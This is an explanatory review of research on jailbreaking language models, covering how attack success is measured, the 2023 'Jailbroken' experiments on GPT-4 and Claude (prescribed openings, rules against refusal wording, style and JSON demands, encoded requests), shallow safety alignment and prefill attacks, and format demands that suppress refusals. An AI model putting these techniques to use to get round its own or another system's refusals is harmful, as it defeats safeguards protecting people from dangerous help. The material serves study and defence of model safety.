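# How Output-Format Demands and Obfuscated Wording Change Whether Language Models Refuse Harmful Requests

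## What a jailbreak is and how its success is measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or harassment. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training should have made it refuse. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it in nearly the same way, as a prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs".

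Some jailbreaks are elaborate, giving the model a fictional role to play or adding a string of characters found by automated search. Others make only a small change to the request, such as asking for the same harmful content as a list or wording the request so that its meaning is harder to see. It is hard to understand why such small changes matter without knowing how a model generates text and what a refusal consists of.

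### How a model writes, and how it learns to refuse

A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes in all the text so far, meaning the user's prompt plus whatever it has already written of its answer, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. In the notation of Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the probability of the next token is $p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})$, where $x_{1:n}$ is the text so far. The probability of a whole answer of $H$ tokens is the product of the steps:

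$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Every token therefore affects the ones after it. The model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on another.

The probabilities come from training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), *pre-training* exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular way of responding. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes answers, and the training procedure rewards good ones and penalizes bad ones.

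Safety training is the part of this process that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The model first learns from sample answers that refuse such requests, and later is rewarded for refusing them. This doesn't require removing what the model learned earlier. Zou and colleagues describe safety training as after-the-fact repair of models that can already generate harmful content.

For years, safety training taught models to either comply or refuse, based on a guess about the user's intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how fragile this approach can be in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical information, worded differently. The model refused the one that sounded more like a person planning harm and answered the other in full.

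OpenAI changed its training method for GPT-5 in August 2025. The new method scores each answer for safety, $s$, and helpfulness, $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, $h \cdot s$. A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a polite refusal that points to a safe alternative can still get some. Models trained this way may answer in full, answer only in general terms, or decline and redirect. The general answers make it harder to sort responses into refusals and non-refusals.

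### A refusal is a piece of text

Nothing in the model shuts off when it refuses. It writes the refusal token by token, as it would write a recipe. (Some products add a separate classifier that can block a request or an answer from outside, which is a different mechanism.)

Refusals also tend to be worded alike. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two small open models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". The rest of a refusal is fairly predictable too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusal wording, includes expressions of regret, offers of other help, and reminders that the speaker is only an AI.

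The pattern has exceptions. The labelling guide in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) has a category for refusals that first offer help and then decline. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals into five framings, one of which is claiming to be unable to do the task.

Refusals sound alike partly because training examples often join a stock refusal sentence to a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) replaced the stock sentence with 15 different phrasings and left the reasons unchanged. The resulting models answered more of the harmless requests that look harmful, but still fewer than models trained on the reasons alone. The wording of refusals in training therefore affects how readily a model refuses, as well as how its refusals sound.

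A typical refusal is a sentence or two of polite prose that opens with an apology or an "I cannot". Refusals are rarely written as numbered lists, tables or limericks, which is a reason to suspect that demanding one of those formats could change whether the model refuses. NIST similarly argues that because refusals are usually professionally worded, an instruction to write unprofessionally may make them less likely.

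### Four parts of a prompt

Suppose someone types: "hey, gimme ten healthy snacks, numbered list pls". The prompt has separable parts.

- **What is wanted:** ideas for healthy snacks.
- **The form of answer demanded:** a numbered list with ten entries.
- **The tone:** casual, with slang.
- **Any disguise:** none here, though the same person could have written the sentence in a simple code or in a language the model rarely meets.

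Each part can change independently of the others. The snacks could be listed in a paragraph and the request could be worded formally, but the person would still want snacks. When a request is harmful, the first part should determine whether the model refuses, and the experiments on format and wording test whether the other three also determine it. The last part is usually called *obfuscation*, which is wording or encoding that hides the meaning of a request or an answer from safeguards but still lets the model recover it.

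The boundaries between these categories are not perfectly clear. A demand for a poem sets both form and tone, and a request in Zulu is disguised only if its writer could have used another language.

The form of an answer can also be set by the prompt or by the software that generates the text. A *format demand* is an instruction in the prompt. It may make a refusal less likely, but the model can ignore it and answer a yes-or-no question with "I'd rather not say". An *enforced format* is applied by the software, which rules out every token that would break the format at each step. This method, called constrained decoding, can make the usual refusal impossible to write. If only "yes" and "no" are allowed, "I'd rather not say" cannot appear, whatever probability the model gave it.

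### Counting successes

To measure any of this, researchers need a stock of harmful requests. Four collections recur in the experiments:

- **AdvBench** (July 2023), by Zou and colleagues, has 500 harmful instructions, plus 500 harmful strings for a separate test.
- **HarmBench** (February 2024), by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve images.
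- **StrongREJECT** (February 2024), by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, has 313 requests with answers that a person can check.
- **SORRY-Bench** (June 2024), by Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, has 440 requests spread evenly over 44 topics, each also reworded in 20 ways. Its name comes from the way refusals usually begin.

The collections differ in quality. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 instructions in AdvBench are requests for the same thing, so a model that is vulnerable to that one request can seem vulnerable in general.

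The standard measure is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of harmful requests for which a judge finds that the model complied. Compliance means an answer that gives the requested help, in whole or in part. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another model. For $N$ requests,

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J(q_i,a_i)$$

where $q_i$ is a request, $a_i$ is the model's answer, and $J$ is 1 if the judge finds compliance and 0 if not.

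The same answers can give different ASRs depending on what $J$ counts as a success. Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 harmful requests and it refuses 70. Of the other 30 answers, 12 contain something a wrongdoer could use, and 18 answer the wrong question, go off topic or offer only platitudes. The ASR is 30% if $J$ counts every answer that isn't a refusal, but 12% if it counts only usable help.

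Real gaps can be far wider. For one family of attacks, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 96.0% with a judge of the first kind and 2.7% with a judge of the second.

The crudest judges search the answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and count a success if they find none. They take little compute but fail easily. Niloy and Rahaman (2026) found in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* that their judge had missed refusals typed with curly apostrophes. More careful judges assess the answer's content. Under the rule Xie and colleagues use, an answer counts as compliance if it supplies the requested help and as a refusal if it doesn't, whether it opens with "I'm sorry" or "Sure".

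StrongREJECT goes further and grades usefulness. A judge model decides whether the answer refused (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

If the model does not refuse and its answer is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for conviction, the score is (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63. A refusal or a nonsensical answer scores 0.

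Souly and colleagues compared several judges with five human raters, using 1,361 answers. On the same scale of 0 to 1, phrase matching scored answers 0.48 too high on average. The StrongREJECT judge was off by 0.01, and HarmBench's classifier did about as well. A high ASR from phrase matching alone is therefore weak evidence that a model gave real help. It may still be decent evidence that the model failed to refuse, which is what matters for some questions.

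Besides the judge, the permitted answer length and the number of attempts also affect the measured ASR. Mazeika and colleagues found that answer length could shift a phrase-matching ASR by up to 30%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$, so a trick that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a model from 2023, 100 times each without using any trick. For half of the requests, their stricter judge counted at least one answer as a success.

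Some testers measure how long a jailbreak takes instead of how often attempts succeed. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes on other harmful topics, a difference that a single overall ASR would not show.

### Matched pairs

For these reasons, it is risky to compare ASRs across studies. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) draw an analogy to medical trials, where a new treatment can't be judged better because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year rate. They argue that ASR comparisons are often flawed in this way, because the two rates measure different things or the judge does not measure what the researchers say it does.

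To measure the effect of format or wording, researchers can pose each request in two forms and change nothing else. If a model complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests when they are asked plainly, and with 35 when the same requests are phrased as demands for a list, the list format raises compliance by 15 percentage points. (This is a relative increase of 75%, which sounds much larger.) The pairs also show how responses to individual requests changed. For example, 19 requests could have gone from refusal to compliance and 4 the other way.

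If a study instead took 100 list requests from one collection and 100 plain ones from another, the list requests might succeed more often simply because they ask for milder things. In a matched pair, the harm is the same in both requests, so it cannot explain the difference. Jailbreak research has an advantage over medicine here, because the same model can receive a request in both forms, while a patient in a trial usually gets only one of the treatments.

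*When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. The researchers took requests from seven collections, including the four above, and had a model split each one into a style phrase and a core. In their harmless example, "create a list of healthy snacks", the style phrase is "create a list of" and the core is "healthy snacks". The model could delete words but not rephrase them, and a second model checked the result. That left 2,134 requests, each with a version stripped of its style phrase. The researchers gave both versions to the same 36 models, used the same judge, and compared the rates with a paired t-test, a statistical test for measurements that come in pairs.

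Comparing a matched pair of prompts can still give misleading results. A model might respond differently to "Healthy snacks" because the prompt is vague, rather than because it no longer asks for a list. A simple rule that checks for set phrases may also miss a refusal written in a table. And when the software picks tokens partly at random, a few requests will change between refused and answered on a second run of the same prompts, so a gap of two or three percentage points on 100 requests is weak evidence that the change in wording had an effect.

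## The 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude that separated prompts into components

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) added components to plain requests, first one at a time and then in combination. Two years later, Xiao and colleagues worked in the other direction, removing style phrases from harmful requests. Users had been sharing ChatGPT jailbreaks on social media since the chatbot's release, and the companies had been updating their models in response, but no one had systematically explained why the prompts worked. *Jailbroken* proposed two explanations that researchers still use.

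### Two ways for safety training to fail

The first is *competing objectives*. Companies trained the chatbots of 2023 to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict, because a polite refusal is a plausible reply to a harmful question. A jailbreak can make them conflict with a prompt in which a refusal would break an instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text. Sometimes the training to refuse then has less influence than the other training, and the model complies.

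The second is *mismatched generalization*. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can follow harmful requests written in forms for which its training included no examples of refusal.

If the failures come from a gap in the safety training examples, a company can add the missing kind, at least until someone finds another gap. More examples might not help if the cause is a conflict between training goals.

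Wei and colleagues built three types of component to test competing objectives:

- A *prescribed opening* tells the model which words to begin its answer with. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalizes models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to obey. Once the cheerful opening is on the page, a refusal would be an odd way to go on. (Later work on how strongly safety training depends on an answer's first tokens fits this account.)
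- *Rules against refusal wording* forbid apologies, disclaimers and the words that refusals usually contain. They lower the probability of the tokens that normally start a refusal, and a model that has started to answer will usually continue.
- A *style demand* asks for a form in which the usual professional refusal is unlikely, such as very short words, or JSON, a data format that programs exchange.

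*Encoded text* was the main test of mismatched generalization. The request, the answer or both were in a standard computer encoding that looks like a jumble of letters and digits. Large models had learned to read and write this encoding in pre-training, but their safety training probably contained no requests in it. This is uncertain because the companies' training data was not public.

Format demands fit partly under both headings. Wei and colleagues use a JSON demand as a style component, which puts it under competing objectives, but they also list unusual output formats among the abilities that safety training may have missed. A model asked for JSON might fail to refuse because the instruction outweighs its tendency to refuse, or because its training included no refusals written in JSON. Their experiments could not show which explanation is correct.

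### Models, requests and labels

The researchers tested three models announced in March or April 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 were among the most capable and most heavily safety-trained models of the time. The researchers collected the answers between April 26 and May 6. The software always picked the most probable token, so each prompt got one answer.

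The main set had 32 harmful requests. The researchers took 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, using every example in it, and adapted the other 16 from Anthropic's records of people trying to make its models misbehave. Examples like these had informed the models' safety training, so these requests should have been among the easiest to refuse.

The researchers used a second set to test whether the strongest prompts worked more widely. GPT-4 wrote 500 harmful requests, and the researchers removed near-duplicates and any request that GPT-4 or Claude v1.3 answered when asked plainly. They did not look at the remaining 317 until they had collected the data. Because of the filter, the success rate without a jailbreak is zero on this set.

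The authors labelled every answer by hand, partly because an automatic judge would have struggled with encoded answers full of errors. An answer counted as a refusal if the model declined the harmful part, even if it did the rest of what the prompt asked. It counted as a successful jailbreak if it was harmful and on topic. All other answers, such as those to a misread question, were labelled "unclear". This method is stricter than searching for stock phrases, but unlike StrongREJECT, it doesn't measure whether an answer was useful. The authors report only that the answers often seemed informative and accurate.

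The team also put one harmless question through every method, to check that the model could still answer at all.

### Single components and combinations

The table shows the percentage of the 32 requests on which each method succeeded, as Wei and colleagues report it. Each request accounts for about three percentage points.

| Component | Explanation tested | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
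|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | – | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Prescribed opening | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Rules against refusal wording | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Style demand: short words | Competing objectives | 22% | 25% | 69% |
| Style demand: JSON | Mainly competing objectives | 34% | 9% | 28% |
| Encoded request and answer | Mismatched generalization | 34% | 38% | 3% |
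| Opening, refusal rules and encoding | Both | 56% | 66% | 0% |
| The same plus a style demand | Both | 69% | 84% | 3% |
| The same plus a request for website content | Both | 94% | 81% | 3% |

None of these components alone succeeded on more than 38% of requests on either model, while the best combinations reached 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude v1.3. The results held up on the 317 new requests, where the largest combination succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude v1.3. They also roughly held when the software picked tokens partly at random, with the largest combination succeeding on 84% of the original 32 requests on GPT-4 instead of 94%.

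The paper also reports a 100% success rate for an attacker who can try all 28 methods and needs only one to work. This test is much more generous to the attacker because it allows repeated attempts, as discussed earlier.

How much do the components gain from being together? Suppose the opening, the refusal rules and the encoding each had an independent chance of working on GPT-4, at the rates in the table. The chance that at least one of them worked would be

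$$1-(1-0.22)(1-0.25)(1-0.34)\approx 0.61$$

The actual combination reached 56% on GPT-4, no better than this simple calculation predicts. On Claude v1.3 the same calculation gives 48%, but the combination reached 66%, even though the prescribed opening had never worked there by itself. The combination was clearly more effective than any single component, but it is less clear whether the components reinforced each other, and 32 requests are too few to settle it. Adding the last component raised the success rate on GPT-4 by 25 points, but on Claude it led to one fewer success.

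Later tests found similar effects in newer models. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports a small test on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, in which one component worked in one of seven categories of harm and a combination worked in five. The best pair of components did as well as all three. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, combinations of simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many requests on two of four frontier models, while the other two resisted them.

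### What the control versions show about cause

A longer, stranger prompt might confuse a model regardless of content. To rule this out, Wei and colleagues wrote control versions that kept a component's form but changed its content.

The researchers inverted the rules against refusal wording, so that the prompt encouraged apologies and disclaimers. The attack's success rate fell from 25% to zero on GPT-4, from 16% to zero on Claude v1.3 and from 28% to zero on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also replaced the prescribed opening with a plain greeting. That lowered the rate from 22% to 6% on GPT-4 and from 28% to 3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, while on Claude v1.3 it was already zero. The GPT-4 drop is only five requests, but the drop on GPT-3.5 Turbo makes it more convincing. Since the prompts were otherwise built alike, the content of the components must have caused most of the difference.

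This is better evidence of cause than most jailbreak studies had at the time, but it has two gaps. First, the inverted rules were not neutral, because they invited a refusal. If a list of rules makes compliance more likely regardless of its content, that invitation could have masked the effect. Rules unrelated to refusing would have been a better control.

The short-words demand used the same layout as the refusal rules but never mentioned refusing, and it worked about as well on GPT-4 and better on the other two models. Wei and colleagues would say this is because ordinary refusals are hard to write in short words. They may be right, but they ran no control for the style demands, such as a style rule that a normal refusal would already satisfy. The results therefore show that models complied more often when a request came with some style demands than when it was plain, but not which property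 of those demands was responsible.

In the controls for encoding, encoding only the request worked on 9% of requests on GPT-4 and none on Claude v1.3, while encoding only the answer worked on 6% and 3%. Encoding both worked on 34% and 38%. Encoding the request should have been enough if the only problem were that safety training had never covered encoded requests. The paper suggests that the part of the answer already written affects whether the model refuses, which is also how a prescribed opening is supposed to work. It concludes that encoding the request mattered more than encoding the answer, but the difference on GPT-4 was a single request, and the result on Claude v1.3 was the reverse. Later studies have tested many more encodings.

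None of this shows what happens inside a model, because the authors had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude. They called for tests on open models, and *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) reports such tests on five open models from three families. Jailbreaks can work by suppressing the features that refusal depends on, where features are patterns of internal activity that researchers can measure and alter. Strengthening whatever suppresses such a feature was enough to stop models from refusing, even without a jailbreak in the prompt. Restoring a single feature rarely brought the refusal back, so refusal seems to depend on many features jointly.

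This fits the idea that something else in the prompt can outweigh a refusal, but it doesn't confirm the 2023 account of any particular component, because those tests used jailbreak prompts that another model had rewritten repeatedly until they worked.

### Do larger models need equally capable safeguards?

Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone, meaning larger models and more data, would not fix either problem. They also argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

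Their case against scale starts from the training objective. For InstructGPT, the earlier OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 was based, reinforcement learning maximized roughly

$$\text{reward}-\beta\,(\text{distance from the starting model})+\gamma\,(\text{fit to pre-training text})$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much the last two terms count. A model trained this way gives up some reward for safe answers in order to stay close to what it was before, and a larger model faces the same trade. This shows that a conflict exists but not how often safety should lose it. Companies can also change the objective. Under the product reward that OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, helpfulness can't make up for an unsafe answer, though the pull of pre-training may remain.

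The paper argues that scale can worsen mismatched generalization. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read the encoded requests, and 91% of its answers to them were unclear. GPT-4 could read them and complied with about a third. But in the same table, GPT-4 complied much less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo under the short-words demand (22% against 69%), and the role-play prompts that users were sharing also worked less well on it. The two models differed in safety training as well as capability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale.

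Later experiments mostly support the claim about scale. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) used a set of techniques from the 2023 paper on three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, allowing up to ten attempts per request. The success rate was 99% on the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, and 94% on one with 7 billion. The success rate of a different attack, which automatically searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt, fell from 99% to 73% over the same range. But in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025), that attack's success rate rose with size, from 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. Size alone doesn't seem to have a dependable effect in either direction.

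Those are all small models. In frontier models, capability, measured by a science test, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attacks from a public competition ($R^2=0.097$), according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *State of Jailbreaks* describes the trend in the same data as slightly positive. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on the competition, notes that GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust.

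Deliberate effort appears to matter much more. The institute needed 10 minutes of expert time to jailbreak one leading system on biological misuse and over 7 hours for another released six months later. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports that the cost of jailbreaking four leading models under identical conditions varied more than a hundredfold.

Scale may still help a company that is also training against attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models learned from fewer examples of attacks and often transferred the defence better to attacks they hadn't seen. Attackers who kept doubling their computing power still gained on defenders who did the same, but the attackers' advantage shrank as models grew. This result is consistent with the claim that scale alone will not help, but not with the broader claim that scale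 will not help at all.

Later evidence also supports the two explanations behind the claim, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, after each stage of its post-training. The 2023 techniques succeeded on 50% of requests after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after training on human preferences and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Training for other goals seems to have weakened the model's tendency to refuse, much as competing objectives would predict. But the researchers also blame preference data that contained few attacks, which is closer to mismatched generalization.

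*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) tuned a model to refuse some kinds of prompt that break off partway, and found that this made it more vulnerable to most of the other kinds. Claude v1.3's resistance was similarly narrow in 2023. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play. Of four popular role-play prompts, three never worked on it and the fourth worked on 3 of 32 requests. With two of these prompts, it also wouldn't answer a harmless question. But encoding and distracting instructions could still get it to answer harmful requests.

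The parity argument is harder to test. In its simplest case, a filter cannot decode an encoding that the model can, so it lets both the request and the answer through. The UK institute uses the same reasoning to explain why a more capable system can be easier to attack when its monitor is weaker. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) makes the argument theoretically, proving that under standard cryptographic assumptions there are serious computational barriers to filtering harmful prompts and answers from outside the model. The proof concerns what a filter can guarantee, and a filter without a guarantee may still stop most real attackers.

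Wei and colleagues said that parity, a very high standard, was probably needed for "complete coverage of the attack surface". The UK AI Security Institute credits added monitoring with part of the rise from minutes to hours, and it still found a jailbreak that worked across many requests in every system it tested. These results are compatible with the strict claim, but they also show that imperfect safeguards can make attacks take much more effort. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that more capable Claude models lose less accuracy when jailbroken, so the consequences of falling short grow with capability.

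Capability alone also doesn't ensure that a model refuses harmful requests. GPT-4 could read the encoded requests as well as any 2023 safeguard could have, but it still answered a third of them.

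## How the opening words of an answer affect the rest

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested several components, one of which was telling a model which words to begin with. In June 2024, Qi and colleagues proposed an explanation that applies to far more than prescribed openings. They argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers, so once an answer has got past those tokens without a refusal, the model continues much as it would have without safety training. They called this *shallow safety alignment*, and later papers have kept the name.

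### Comparing a model before and after safety training

The researchers compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models they were built from. The gap between the probabilities that the two versions give the next token shows how much training changed the model at that point. The researchers measured it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at position $k$ of an answer is

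$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before safety training, and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model after it. The divergence is zero if both models give every token the same probability.

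Suppose only two tokens could come next, one that starts a refusal and one that doesn't. If the base model gives the refusal token a probability of 10% and the safety-trained model gives it 95%, the divergence is

$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.10}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.90}\approx 1.99$$

If the probabilities are 55% and 60%, it is only about 0.005.

To see how the divergence changes over a harmful answer, the researchers had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 330 harmful instructions, then measured $D_k$ at each position of those answers. For both models, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Safety training had made the models far less likely to begin a harmful answer, but had done much less to stop them from continuing one.

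The curve alone is not conclusive, because the chat versions differ from the base models in all their post-training, not only the safety part, and earlier researchers had seen a similar decline on text unrelated to safety. Fixing the opening words is a more direct test.

### Fixing the first words

With an open model, the software can fix the first words of an answer and let the model write the rest. The researchers first did this with the base models, which had no safety training, and started their answers with refusal phrases. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as harmful. These are the shares of harmful answers that Qi and colleagues report:

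| Fixed opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no fixed opening, the safety-trained versions gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the same instructions. Opening with a few words of refusal therefore made the base models almost as safe as the trained ones. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who say they can't help usually don't go on to help. Safety training could take advantage of this by teaching a model only to begin with a refusal.

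The researchers then did the opposite, starting the safety-trained models' answers with the first tokens of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens, but only to 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with forty.

These openings came from harmful answers, so they may have supplied some of the content as well as preventing a refusal. The researchers did not try a neutral opening, such as a bare list number, which would have separated the two effects. The openings had a large effect, but even when they were forty tokens long, about 43% of the answers did not reach the judge's highest rating.

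A retraining experiment also supports the idea that the opening words of an answer affect the rest. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. The same training raised the rate to only 4.6% when a penalty mainly kept the first five tokens of each answer close to the original model's. On Gemma, the penalty lowered the rate after training from 81.6% to 1.9%.

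### Why training mostly changes the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. First, people who write sample answers for training don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then refuse. Second, reinforcement learning scores the model on answers it writes itself, and once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it produces almost no partly harmful answers to penalize. In the extreme case, training could give the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0 and leave every later token at 1. The whole answer would then have a probability of 0, but supplying that first token would bring back the rest.

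Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turned the second reason into a proof. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens. The training signal at position $t$ is the average, over possible beginnings, of

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)$$

The second term is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to make token $y_t$ more likely. If the first few tokens already determine how harmful the answer will be, $h_t$ is the same whichever token comes next, so the covariance is zero and training changes nothing at that position. More data or better optimization would not help, because the objective produces no gradient for the later tokens. In practice, the first few tokens rarely determine an answer's harm completely, and Young shows that a position with a small influence on harm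 gets a weak signal rather than none.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a different explanation. Once a refusal has begun, even a base model can predict much of the rest, so training on those tokens teaches it little. Their proof assumes that the base model is nearly certain of each later token, but on real answers the model's probabilities for these tokens levelled off at around 0.5. At that value, their formula does not guarantee a weaker training signal, so the measurements fit the explanation but do not confirm the proof.

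Safety training can also be shallow to different degrees. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowered the log-probability of tokens in unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with training in stages. Ordinary safety training can thus affect tokens well past the opening, though perhaps not strongly enough to stop a harmful answer that is under way.

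### What tests on newer models confirmed and revised

Newer models are still sensitive to how an answer begins. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that starting a response with 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusals on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10% for models including OpenAI's open gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found that all 50 open models they tested were vulnerable, and that larger models were generally no more robust.

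Other work has found that a refusal is usually predictable before the model writes its opening words, which revises the idea that the model decides while writing them. In seven open models, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* used a simple classifier to read the internal state at the last token of the prompt. The classifier predicted refusals almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.992 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

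The opening words of an answer normally match the model's internal state. Fixing those words in advance can break that match, so the model may answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Zhang and colleagues found that open models still carried a clear internal signal of harm partway through a harmful answer, which could be read by inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The same insertion raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. The models could apparently still detect the harm, but they usually continued the answer unless something interrupted it.

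Reasoning models complicate this further, because they write out a stretch of thinking before they answer.

- Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open reasoning models. The internal state at the first token of thinking predicted whether the model would refuse, with scores of 0.84 to 0.95, but the token itself predicted little. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the thinking.
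- *First Token Matters* (2026) found that words such as "Okay" became likely openings for the thinking whether or not the final answer was harmful. An agreeable first word is therefore weaker evidence of compliance in these models.
- *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) located a second sensitive point. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the internal refusal signal dropped sharply just before the final answer began. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

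This evidence does not show that safety training affects only wording. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and settings and does not establish that the rest of a model stays unchanged.

### What this implies for format demands

A demand for a numbered list asks the model to begin with "1." rather than "I cannot". If the opening has as much influence as these experiments suggest, the demand could prevent a refusal without changing anything about the harm requested. The overall chance of refusal depends on how likely each opening $o$ is and how often the model refuses after it:

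$$P(\text{refuse})=\sum_{o}P(o)\,P(\text{refuse}\mid o)$$

In a hypothetical example, a model opens with a refusal phrase 95% of the time and always refuses when it does. After any other opening, it refuses 20% of the time. Its overall refusal rate is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 96%. If demanding a list cuts refusal openings to 40%, the overall rate falls to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.2, or 52%.

This is an inference that Qi and colleagues did not test. Their software forced the opening words, but a model can ignore a demand in the prompt. It can also write "1." and then refuse. The calculation allows for this, but the experiments did not measure it.

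Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tested the first half of the inference on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge that Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused when asked without answer options. Among its answers to the open-ended questions, 99.5% of refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of the others, so the probability that an answer begins with "I" is a good stand-in for refusal. That probability was about 0.5 when the options were shown without a format instruction, and about 0.05 when the model was told to reply with a single letter. Telling the model only that it was answering a multiple-choice question left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. The result held for three phrasings, and Qwen3-8B behaved similarly.

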